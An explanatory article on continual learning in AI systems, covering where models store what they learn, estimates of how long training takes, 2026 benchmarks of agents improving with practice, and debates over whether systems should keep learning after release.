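# Continual-learning AI systems: how long they must learn before release, and why learning in use is hard to make safe

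## What continual learning is, and where a system stores what it learns

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience over time while keeping earlier learning intact. A new employee, for example, picks up the habits of an office over some months without losing the skills they already had. With most of the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, the developer stops training before release, and the model then stays the same until the developer replaces it. Interest in continual learning comes largely from the wish for systems that keep improving through use.

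### How a model learns before its release

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* treats this updating of weights as the core of learning. A saved copy of the weights, which developers call a checkpoint, therefore holds whatever the model has learned up to that point.

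Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, during which the network works through a vast body of text and predicts, over and over, the next token (a word or a piece of one). Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, give the penalty that training drives down. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

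where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11. Each training step nudges the weights towards a lower average cost.

After pre-training, a model does little except continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, and afterwards apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared pre-training to a child copying its parents and reinforcement learning to a child experimenting with the world.

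Then the developer freezes the weights. A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it, even when a user praises an answer. The developer may collect such feedback, train a new version on it, then test and release that version. Training and use still happen at separate times, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current safety testing depends on that separation.

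Frozen models go out of date, and training one again from scratch costs too much to do often. Chen and colleagues state the alternative formally. K tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data D, and a single set of weights θ should do well on all of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here ℓ measures how far the model's output for an input x is from the right answer y. The sum weights all tasks equally. But the tasks arrive in order, and the data for earlier tasks may be gone by the time the model learns later ones. Training on only the new data then tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities.

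### Monday's correction on Tuesday

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant on Monday for a function that handles dates, and it uses the programming language's standard library. She tells it that her team always uses its own date module, and the assistant rewrites the function. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for another function that handles dates. Whether the assistant uses the team's module this time depends on whether and where the system stored her correction.

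| Where the correction went | Tuesday's function | How long the learning lasts | Whom it reaches | Reading and deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current context | Uses the standard library again, unless she repeats herself | Until the session ends or the text outgrows the available space | One user in one session | Plain text; a new session starts without it |
| External memory | Uses the team's module, if the system finds the note | Until someone changes or deletes the note | Everyone whose assistant reads the same store | Usually plain text; anyone with access can delete a single note |
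| The weights | May use the team's module with no note at all | Until later training overwrites it or the developer restores an old checkpoint | Everyone who uses that copy of the weights | Numbers that people cannot read; no reliable way to remove one lesson |

The context is all the text the model receives as input at one time, including the developer's messages, the assistant's replies and the files she has opened. The model computes each new token from its fixed weights and this text, so a correction in the text changes the output for as long as it stays there. Researchers call this in-context learning. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Amodei described it as real learning, though a little weaker and shorter-term than what a person picks up on the job. He estimated that a million tokens correspond to days or weeks of human reading.

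Amodei expects much longer contexts to close part of the gap. In 2025 he said that nothing prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel objected that users report worse results as contexts grow very long. Amodei said this happens because companies train models on shorter texts than they later let them handle, and he called the rest a problem of engineering and computer memory. He may be right, but products have been slow to offer longer contexts. Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about two million tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts one million, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

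External memory lets a system keep information after a session ends. The system writes a note ("this team uses its own date module"), stores it in a database or a file, and copies it back into the context in a later session. Chatbots that recall a user's name work this way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that the underlying model stays frozen, however elaborate the memory system. The essay also gives the counterargument that, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, large contexts with good retrieval might do the job of learning without any change to the weights.

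The system may fail to find the developer's note, or it may apply the note where it is irrelevant, such as in a hobby project of hers that has nothing to do with the team. *When Memories Get Good* describes the second fault in earlier models and in one newer model, Kimi K2.5, but also reports that models were improving.

A harder limit is that a person or program has to put the lesson into words. Patel's example was a video editor who, over six months, learns an audience's preferences and Patel's own tastes. Amodei replied that a capable system could read the past interviews and the history of edits, and could ask questions. He had a better case for programming, where a model that loads the whole codebase takes in at once what a new hire needs months to learn. Patel agreed that the model learns faster but thought programming was a special case, because the code serves as a written memory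 and few other jobs leave such a record. They disagree, then, about how much of a job's know-how anyone can write down. The lesson about the date module fits in one line, but a sense of which shortcuts the team's senior engineer will tolerate probably does not. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes much of what firms know as unwritten and held by a few experts.

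A system that learns in its weights doesn't need to store a note. The correction becomes a training example, and a training step adjusts the weights slightly. One correction may not be enough to change the function the assistant writes on Tuesday, but many similar corrections can permanently change the code it writes. If all customers share one set of weights, the change reaches all of them, and a programmer at another company may find her assistant avoiding a standard library that suits her well.

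A developer can limit the reach of a weight update by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights on top of it. Transformer compares this to a sticky note in a cookbook. A team can have its own set of extra weights and discard the whole set later. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge into weights to give the model the familiarity of someone who has worked there for several years.

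An operator can delete a stored document that causes harm, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A person who reads the weights sees only numbers such as -0.180 and 0.191. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes a partial exception, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from the weights alone that a small network had learned to play the video game Pong, and it repaired a known fault in a small language model. The repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. For a model of the size that a coding assistant uses, the practical remedy is still to restore an earlier checkpoint, which also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

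Some designs don't fit a single row of the table. Google's Titans places a small memory module beside a frozen core, and the module updates its own weights during use whenever it receives surprising input. A later Google design, Hope, lets different parts of the network change at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that Google's results leave the problem of forgetting unresolved.

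### Useful, and safe to leave learning

Continual learning poses at least two problems. The first is how long a system must learn before it is useful, such as how many Mondays the developer must spend correcting her assistant before it saves her time. The second is whether the system can keep learning safely, so that the version she uses in June still behaves acceptably on everything testers checked in January.

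How long a system must learn before release and how to keep it safe while it learns in use are separate questions. A coding assistant can be useful on its first day, thanks to pre-training, and still pick up bad habits from its users afterwards. An assistant that only keeps notes is comparatively easy to inspect and correct, but it might need months of notes before the team found it worth having. Freezing the weights at release handles both problems crudely, by ending all learning in the weights before anyone uses the system. If the weights keep changing, a test report no longer exactly describes the model in use. Stephanie Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warned that many current methods of evaluation and alignment (making a system behave as people intend) assume a single static model. Better learning algorithms would not remove that difficulty, and would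 probably make it more pressing by making learning in use more common.

### The laboratories' predictions, and December 2026

In June 2025 Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" which nobody would solve within the next few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, summarises Patel's underlying claim that AI could not replace most white-collar workers without this ability. Amodei answered in an interview with the Big Technology Podcast (2025), which came out on 30 July (Transformer dates the remark to August). He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was one more problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". He did not describe the evidence, but offered the precedent of reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years before and which reinforcement learning had overcome. He also doubted that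 the problem mattered so much, arguing that ten million Nobel prize winners who could never read a new textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel remained sceptical. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he took the effort laboratories put into building training tasks as a sign that their models still lacked the core of human learning. Amodei was more cautious than Douglas when he spoke to Patel in early 2026, and saw "a good chance" of a solution within a year or two.

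The releases of autumn 2026 followed the old pattern. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November, as separate, numbered or named models. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, so its knowledge was already more than four months out of date. Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks* reports that Muse Wonder, released in October, has a feature named Active Memory that keeps relevant information across conversations, which sounds like external memory. On 2 December Tech.eu still described the reasoning models that companies use as unable to learn continuously and as needing the same guidance repeatedly. That description supports the pitch of the start-up the article profiles, Devotion AI Labs, which sells a remedy. Even this remedy leaves the frontier model unchanged,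 because a separate model learns how the client firm works and rewrites the prompts sent to the frontier model.

Smaller companies have gone further in updating a model's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated a model from live use every few hours. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has opened a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's work, and that its founders insist on keeping people in control of the process. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, an aim they set out in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

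The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a claim, from a preprint of 16 November, that a model had rewritten its own weights. The model, which has 27 billion weights, could test its edits on practice mathematics problems before submitting them. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate and the model did not learn continually. The newspaper found no independent replication.

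Whether Douglas was wrong depends on what he would find satisfying. He may have meant a general-purpose model whose weights keep improving from its users' corrections. None of these reports describes one from a large laboratory, though the year he gave has a few weeks left. If longer contexts and better notes count, he could argue that he was partly right, but the developer's assistant could already keep a note when he made the prediction. Amodei's "year or two" runs until early 2028.

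## How long the first learning period takes, and what sets its length

How long a system must learn before it is useful depends on how much experience it needs, how fast that experience arrives, and how long the system waits to find out whether it did well. A program that plays a video game can get through centuries of practice in a day, because its developers can run thousands of matches at once and every match soon has a winner. A coding assistant learning a team's habits has to wait for a programmer to read its work.

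### A formula for training time

A simple formula captures most of this:

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{E}{k\,s},\; U\,\tau\right)$$

T is wall-clock time, the time that passes for the developers. E is the experience the system needs, in hours at normal speed. k is the number of copies that gather experience at once, and s is their speed relative to real time. U is the number of updates that must happen in sequence because each builds on the results of the last, and τ is the time one update takes, including the wait for feedback.

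If a system needs 100,000 hours of practice, or a little over 11 years, a thousand copies working at normal speed can finish it in 100 hours. But if the system also has to make 1,000 updates in succession, waiting for feedback may take far longer than the practice.

| Feedback, for example | Time per update | 1,000 successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic test of the code | 10 minutes | About 7 days |
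| Users' reactions to a live product | 5 hours | About 208 days |
| A manager's weekly review | 1 week | About 19 years |

These figures are illustrative, and 1,000 is an arbitrary choice. The five-hour row roughly matches how often Cursor has updated a model from live use. In the last row, doubling the number of copies would save no time, because the manager would still give one review a week. To shorten the period, the developers would have to learn more from each review or find a quicker signal that predicts what the manager will think.

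The formula assumes that practice and updating overlap. If the copies have to stop work during each update, the total is closer to the sum of the two terms than to the larger one. The formula also treats k and U as independent, but in practice more copies supply more experience for each update, which can reduce the number of updates.

### Thirty years of experience in 140 days

*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) estimates the training time for a much more ambitious learner, an AI that starts from nothing and learns as a human brain does. Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, assumed for the sake of argument that the brain runs a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, that people are capable of understanding it, and that somebody will eventually work it out.

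His starting figures came from a draft report on AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra had published the year before. Running a brain takes about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and growing up takes about 30 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so an upbringing takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra called these 30 "subjective" years, meaning years as the learner experiences them. A simulation that runs ten times faster than a brain completes them in three calendar years.

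AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10<sup>23</sup> operations over 14 days of training. Byrnes reasoned that ten times as many operations at the same rate would take 140 days. In the formula, this means a single learner (k = 1) gets 30 years of experience at about 80 times normal speed. The estimate holds only if the brain-like algorithm can be split across many chips at least as well as AlphaStar's was.

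Byrnes also gave evidence that the run could be far slower. The research project AI Impacts had compared the signal traffic between parts of a brain with the rate at which supercomputers move data. By this measure, the supercomputers of 2015 fell short of simulating a brain at normal speed, though by less than a factor of ten. If s can't rise much above 1, training takes decades.

Byrnes thought the comparison was too pessimistic, because the supercomputer benchmark assumes that data travel between random points and therefore mostly from chip to chip, which is slow. Most connections in a brain are short. If 400 chips share the work, each covers a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, and most signals never leave their chip. Byrnes put the traffic between chips at about a thousandth of the headline figure. This was a rough estimate, and he said he was no expert in parallel computing.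 Two ways of counting the nerve fibres that cross a chip's boundary gave answers that differed by a factor of about 17. He also argued more broadly that chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still do it at 100 times the brain's speed. He suspected that 30 years was more than enough, since some 15-year-olds already program better than most adults.

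A different objection is that fast computers don't help if the data arrive slowly. If the learner had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects with a robot body and talking to people, and several bodies couldn't share the work, training would be slow however fast the chips were. Byrnes accepted this but considered such a scenario very unlikely. He expected developers to use books, videos and virtual environments, which a computer can play at high speed, and to add a little real-world practice at the end. He pointed out that people who have grown up in the real world learn to move around in virtual reality very quickly, so the reverse should work too.

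That answer works well for general knowledge and most physical skills, but less well for a particular job. No video shows which shortcuts a team's senior engineer will tolerate, so the system has to learn this from her comments on code, which she makes at her own pace.

Byrnes expected developers to need only one or two full-length runs, plus many small ones, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have trained GPT-3 at full size just once. He concluded that training could plausibly (with a probability above about 25%) add less than five years to the time before such an AI arrives. This claim is much weaker than the 140-day figure, and it covers only the training runs. He allowed perhaps three to six more years to turn a rough first version of the algorithm into mature tools.

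### Why Cotra gave the approach 5%

In her report, Cotra combined several ways of estimating when AI would transform the world, and gave only 5% weight to the one based on a human lifetime. Byrnes quotes her reasons. Given what was known about neural networks, a network that needed only a lifetime's worth of computation to learn would probably have to run on 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per subjective second, at least a thousand times fewer than the brain's estimated 10<sup>15</sup>. She saw no reason to think that engineers had outdone natural selection by so much. The network would also have to learn from problems that last only 1 to 10 seconds, but she thought the most important abilities probably involve much longer problems, in which a learner finds out late whether it did well.

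Her other main reason was that no company had produced a transformative system. If a lifetime's computation were enough, a company could probably have trained one by 2019 for between $30 million and $1 billion, which many companies could have afforded.

Even within this approach, Cotra expected a computer to need about 1,000 times more computation than a brain, partly because many networks already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. On AlphaStar's hardware, a thousandfold increase would turn 140 days into more than 380 years, though a developer could shorten that by buying more chips. Byrnes guessed that the factor was well below 1, because engineers who understand what a circuit does needn't copy its neurons. For example, a programmer can replace a ring of 30 neurons that sends a wave round and round with one line of code that calculates a sine.

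Byrnes replied to most of this that Cotra's evidence concerned neural networks, while he was assuming a different algorithm that nobody yet knew how to run. The reply is sound, but it relies on an assumption that Cotra thought improbable. A commenter said that the argument depended on its assumptions and saw no justification for some of them. Byrnes answered that he was arguing only for what would follow if they were true. His figure of 140 days is therefore of little use for judging the systems that companies train today, which are neural networks of the kind Cotra had in mind.

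### Ten copies of an eight-year-old

Byrnes assumed a single learner that gains its years of experience in sequence. In the comments on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, one reader objected that developers don't train AI that way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at a modest pace. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, used millions of experiences for each update.

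The commenter's argument is that each update to a neural network relies on an estimate of how its weights should change, and an estimate from a few examples is noisy. Pooling the experience of many copies makes the estimate more reliable, so each update can change the weights more. Harder sets of tasks justify pooling more experience. In one image-recognition experiment the commenter cited, a network needed 3,000 successive updates when each used all the data, against 117,000 when each used a small batch. With unlimited hardware, that would cut the wall-clock time by a factor of 39. Extra copies can therefore reduce U as well as speed up the practice.

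Byrnes turned the objection into a thought experiment in which developers make ten copies of an AI at the level of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the developers then combine everything the ten copies learned into one learner that is no worse than if it had done the ten things one after another?

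He was cautiously optimistic that merging the copies would work to some extent, if their subjects are different enough and the developers merge them often enough. He imagined that a machine-learning engineer would say merging would obviously work, and that a biologist would say brains never evolved to do anything like it. His own view was in between because some lessons have to come in order, as multiplication comes before exponents and exponents before advanced algebra.

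The commenter replied that the imaginary biologist was begging the question. Animals can't split and merge themselves, so the fact that they don't is no evidence that their learning algorithm couldn't. The commenter added that someone facing a maze full of traps would also be glad to watch others run through it first. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful but didn't know whether it would cut 30 subjective years to 15, five or two.

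The commenter is right that merging copies works for today's neural networks, at least when all the copies face the same kind of task and the developers merge them after every update. It's less clear what happens when the lessons conflict. If one team wants its own date module and another wants the standard library, pooling their corrections gives the shared model conflicting lessons, and adding copies only adds more of both. Pooling also doesn't help when each lesson depends on what the previous one revealed.

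### Practice in games and on robots

Fast learning is easiest in games. According to a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, AlphaStar first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games, then played 13,300 years of games against itself before it reached the Grandmaster rank. If those years belong to the same 14-day run that Byrnes used, AlphaStar gained experience about 350,000 times faster than real time. By the essay's estimate, a human player reaches a competitive level in well under a year. AlphaStar therefore took less calendar time than a person but needed more than ten thousand times as much play.

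OpenAI trained OpenAI Five for months, continuing through changes to the game instead of restarting each time. This is an early case of a system that had to adapt as its environment changed, though it learned in a simulator, where a mistake could at worst lose a match.

Other researchers have tried to cut the amount of play. The agent EfficientZero V2 learns a model of the game and uses it to predict the results of different moves. It also goes back over old experience as that model improves. The LessWrong essay reports that the agent scored on average 2.43 times the human baseline after about two hours of play on each of a set of old Atari games. It still did badly at games that reward a player only after long exploration. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself. Both systems replace real experience with computation,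 which shortens E but makes each update slower. This makes sense where real experience is slow or expensive to collect.

A real robot can't practise faster than real time. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and kinds of robot, then went through one or more rounds of practice for each new job.

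1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the recordings to estimate how far the robot is from finishing.
3. The robot model trains on the recorded actions, each with a label that marks whether it moved the work along better than expected.

The label comes from a quantity called the advantage. In simplified form, for an action a at moment t it is

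$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where o is what the robot observes, r is the reward at each step and V is the second network's estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose each step costs one point, and the network expects a robot holding a crumpled shirt to need 50 more steps, so V is −50. Ten steps later the shirt is nearly flat and V is −30. The advantage is −10 − 30 + 50, or +10, because the robot has done 20 steps' worth of work in ten. The robot model learns from the bad actions as well as the good ones, and at work it receives the instruction to act as the good examples did.

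Amin and colleagues report that, on some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are the company's own results. The robot collects a batch of attempts before the model trains on them, so the developers wait for real-world attempts only once per round. This keeps U·τ small, although every attempt still happens at normal speed.

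### Learning a job with frozen weights

Several 2026 benchmarks measure how quickly language-model agents improve with practice when their weights are frozen and they rely on records of earlier work.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games whose rules an agent can't know in advance. In one, working hard doesn't help a player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. An agent plays each game five times, or ten if the game is hard, and can carry what it learned from one attempt to the next. The benchmark measures how much the agent improves from the first few attempts to the last few, using the same scale for all the games.

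The most telling comparison is within one model, Kimi K3, which gained 16.9 points with full records of its earlier attempts but only 0.3 points when the records were wiped between attempts. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the records.

Kimi K3 also did better with full records than with most methods that condense experience into rules, because a rule can be wrong. In a gem-making game, the EvoTest method responded to one failed combination by adding an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The advantage of full records mostly disappeared with Claude Opus 5, so the finding may not hold for every model.

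Li and colleagues report that the best human players scored higher than any agent, with an average peak of 84.3 points against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 in the main comparison. These players also improved faster, by 7.3 points per attempt against 5.2. But for each game the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 college students, while an agent's score is an average over its runs. The top five students averaged 75.1, below Opus 5.5. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the quickest people learn an unfamiliar game at least as fast as the best agents.

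In half of the games, the characters or the layout change from one attempt to the next while the rules stay the same. This is closer to a job, where the same task rarely repeats exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same game repeated, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's rate of improvement fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. The weaker systems sometimes learned which action had worked but not why, and kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

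*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on office work instead of games. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer at a chip company reviews an upgrade, then diagnoses a bug, tests a fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 jobs, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. That run took about 59 hours of working time and cost $721.

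The marking is severe because an agent fails an assignment if it misses any one of its requirements, which average 27, and every later assignment in that job then counts as failed too. The exam is also less informative about learning than its name suggests. Feedback and a second try together added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, but the results do not show how much of that gain came from the feedback and how much from trying again. The researchers also did not run the agents with their memories wiped before each job, although *Continual Learning Exam* describes that comparison as the way to measure what agents carry over between jobs.

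The clearest learning curves come from ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*. The company's researchers gave five models 134 long tasks, such as reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from raw data, and let them work on each for 12 hours with feedback along the way. Human experts needed 57 hours on average for such a task. Single runs were jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. In the gravitational-wave task, only 27 of an agent's 224 submissions improved its best score by a noticeable amount. But the average over all tasks followed a smooth curve,

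$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where S is the best score so far, S<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the climb is. With β at 1 and a midpoint of two hours, the score stands at half the ceiling after two hours, at two thirds after four and at 80% after eight.

The researchers explain the curve by treating each task as a web of small gains, in which every gain makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share already won, progress needs both won gains to build on and unwon gains to find, so its speed is proportional to x(1 − x). The search also grows many times larger with each increase in difficulty, so progress depends on the logarithm of time:

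$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta x(1-x)$$

Solving this equation gives the curve. The theory is appealing, but the data don't clearly favor its curve over three other S-shaped curves, which have typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one.

The length of a learning period depends more on the shape of the learning curve than on the theory behind it. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. It reached three quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time, and more hours at the same rate of improvement would not have brought it near 100.

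*EdgeBench* also compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs that shared nothing. Across 17 tasks, the continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six scored 36.1, so accumulated experience helped more than the same number of hours split into separate runs. But the six short runs could have run in parallel and finished in two hours, and the researchers never merged what the runs learned. The result therefore shows what copies lose when they don't share, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question.

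On a subset of 18 tasks where all models started with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The researchers estimate that this learning speed doubles about every three months. Similar starting scores make the comparison fairer, but the newer models may still have known more methods to try, in which case part of the speed-up came from what they had learned before the task began.

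### The teenager who learns to drive

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles. The LessWrong essay argues that this comparison is unfair, though people often take it as proof that neural networks have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they learn little from each piece of experience. The teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to steer their own body. Driving lessons only adapt that knowledge to a car, much as developers fine-tune a model after pre-training.

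A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much earlier learning helps people learn a new game. They took a simple video game and disguised the objects a newcomer would recognise, such as ladders, keys and spikes. Ordinary players finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 when the main visual clues were hidden. A learning program with no prior knowledge of such objects was largely unaffected by most of the same changes.

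In the formula, prior training reduces the amount of experience a new task requires. It doesn't reduce the total, because someone has to supply the earlier experience too, but a developer can gather that experience once and use it for many tasks. The same is true of Physical Intelligence's robots, which began practising after training on tens of thousands of hours of people's demonstrations, and of a coding assistant trained on a vast amount of code before its first customer uses it.

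Byrnes, whose views the essay criticises, replied in the comments that he accepted all this about the teenager. But he argued that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, then 30 hours of driving lessons, and end up with a driver as good as a human. If such an algorithm existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. On this view, the brain still has an advantage when the amount of prior experience is equal.

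Byrnes also questioned how much the quantity of a child's experience explains. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. According to the essay, the child has also taken in a stream of sights, sounds and sensations that may match the model's data in volume. But he pointed out that nearly all of that stream is visual, and that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight.

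The essay's author conceded that some ideas are still missing, especially about how a system should learn a general model of the world, but attributed much of the difference to network size. A large network needs less data than a small one to reach the same level, and a network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a leading language model typically runs on about 1,100 gigabytes. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

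Two years is still far longer than 30 hours, so even on the author's own estimate, prior learning and size leave a large part of the gap unexplained. Byrnes has the stronger case on that narrower point, but his explanation, a better algorithm that nobody has found, remains a guess.

Both sides of the dispute agree that a learner with the right background picks up a new task much faster, and for a developer deciding how long to train a system, this matters more than the dispute itself. The developer can do the general training before release, using data that a computer reads at high speed. The system must still learn the particular job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, would have it do this at work, where it can learn only as fast as people teach it.

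## Whether to finish learning before release or on the job

Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wants to release a system that learns very well but at first knows little. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that it would be like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. The developer would release the system unfinished, and the release would include "a learning trial-and-error period".

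Sutskever thinks two terms, "AGI" and "pre-training", have misled the field. The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) arose as a reaction to narrow programs such as chess computers, and it suggests a machine that can already do everything. Pre-training strengthened that idea because more of it made models better at nearly everything at once. But he said a human being isn't an AGI by this standard. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn what they need as they go.

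Sutskever also doubts that more preparation would produce the right kind of worker. He imagined two students who both do very well at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. He and Patel both expected the 100-hour student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the 10,000-hour student. He said he had ideas for building a faster learner but wasn't free to discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether his plan would work.

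He did discuss one ingredient, a value function, which is a running estimate of progress like the one Physical Intelligence used to train its robots. A teenager who is driving badly senses it at once, and a chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. A system with a reliable value function could learn on the job without waiting for a manager's review.

### An early release, and copies that pool what they learn

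In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel predicted that a "broken early version" of continual learning would appear well before anything that learns like a person, because laboratories have an incentive to release innovations quickly. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does. One of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027* replied that he gave even odds for the end of 2028. He described an intermediate stage in which developers fine-tune the model every week, and later every day, on a growing share of data from its work.

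Patel expected large gains to follow, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learn, so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. In June 2025 he thought this might produce a superintelligence quite rapidly, even with no further progress in algorithms.

By December he was more cautious. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years after the first versions, and that rivals would soon copy whichever laboratory got there first. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others had not. Nobody has measured this, though it is plausible for knowledge that all consultants share.

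Pooling helps less with knowledge that is specific to one workplace. Patel described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that his field could easily train a model for that. Patel objected that the model would have to learn how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that her next small task would need another round of training. Javed made a similar complaint to Sequoia Capital about updates that combine data from many users. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what the shared model should learn. Patel relayed a possible compromise from the AI writer Beren Millidge, in which specialised copies keep their own skills and periodically send what they have learned back to a central model.

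Patel bases his prediction of early release on commercial incentives, so it doesn't show that early release would be wise. He also defended learning through use on safety grounds, arguing that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever largely agreed, and said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI in stages. But aircraft engineers can test a correction before passengers fly with it, whereas a system that changes its own weights during use learns from experience without that check, unless its developers add one.

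### Why training before release runs short

Sutton and Javed hold that no amount of training before release can be enough, a view they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains many other minds. So anything a system learns is a rough approximation, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the system is in. Sutton gave an example during an interview: he cared what the investors in front of him were thinking, which he could not have learned from any simulation.

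The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must have gone back repeatedly to fix places where the simulation differed from real driving. He would rather the agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience.

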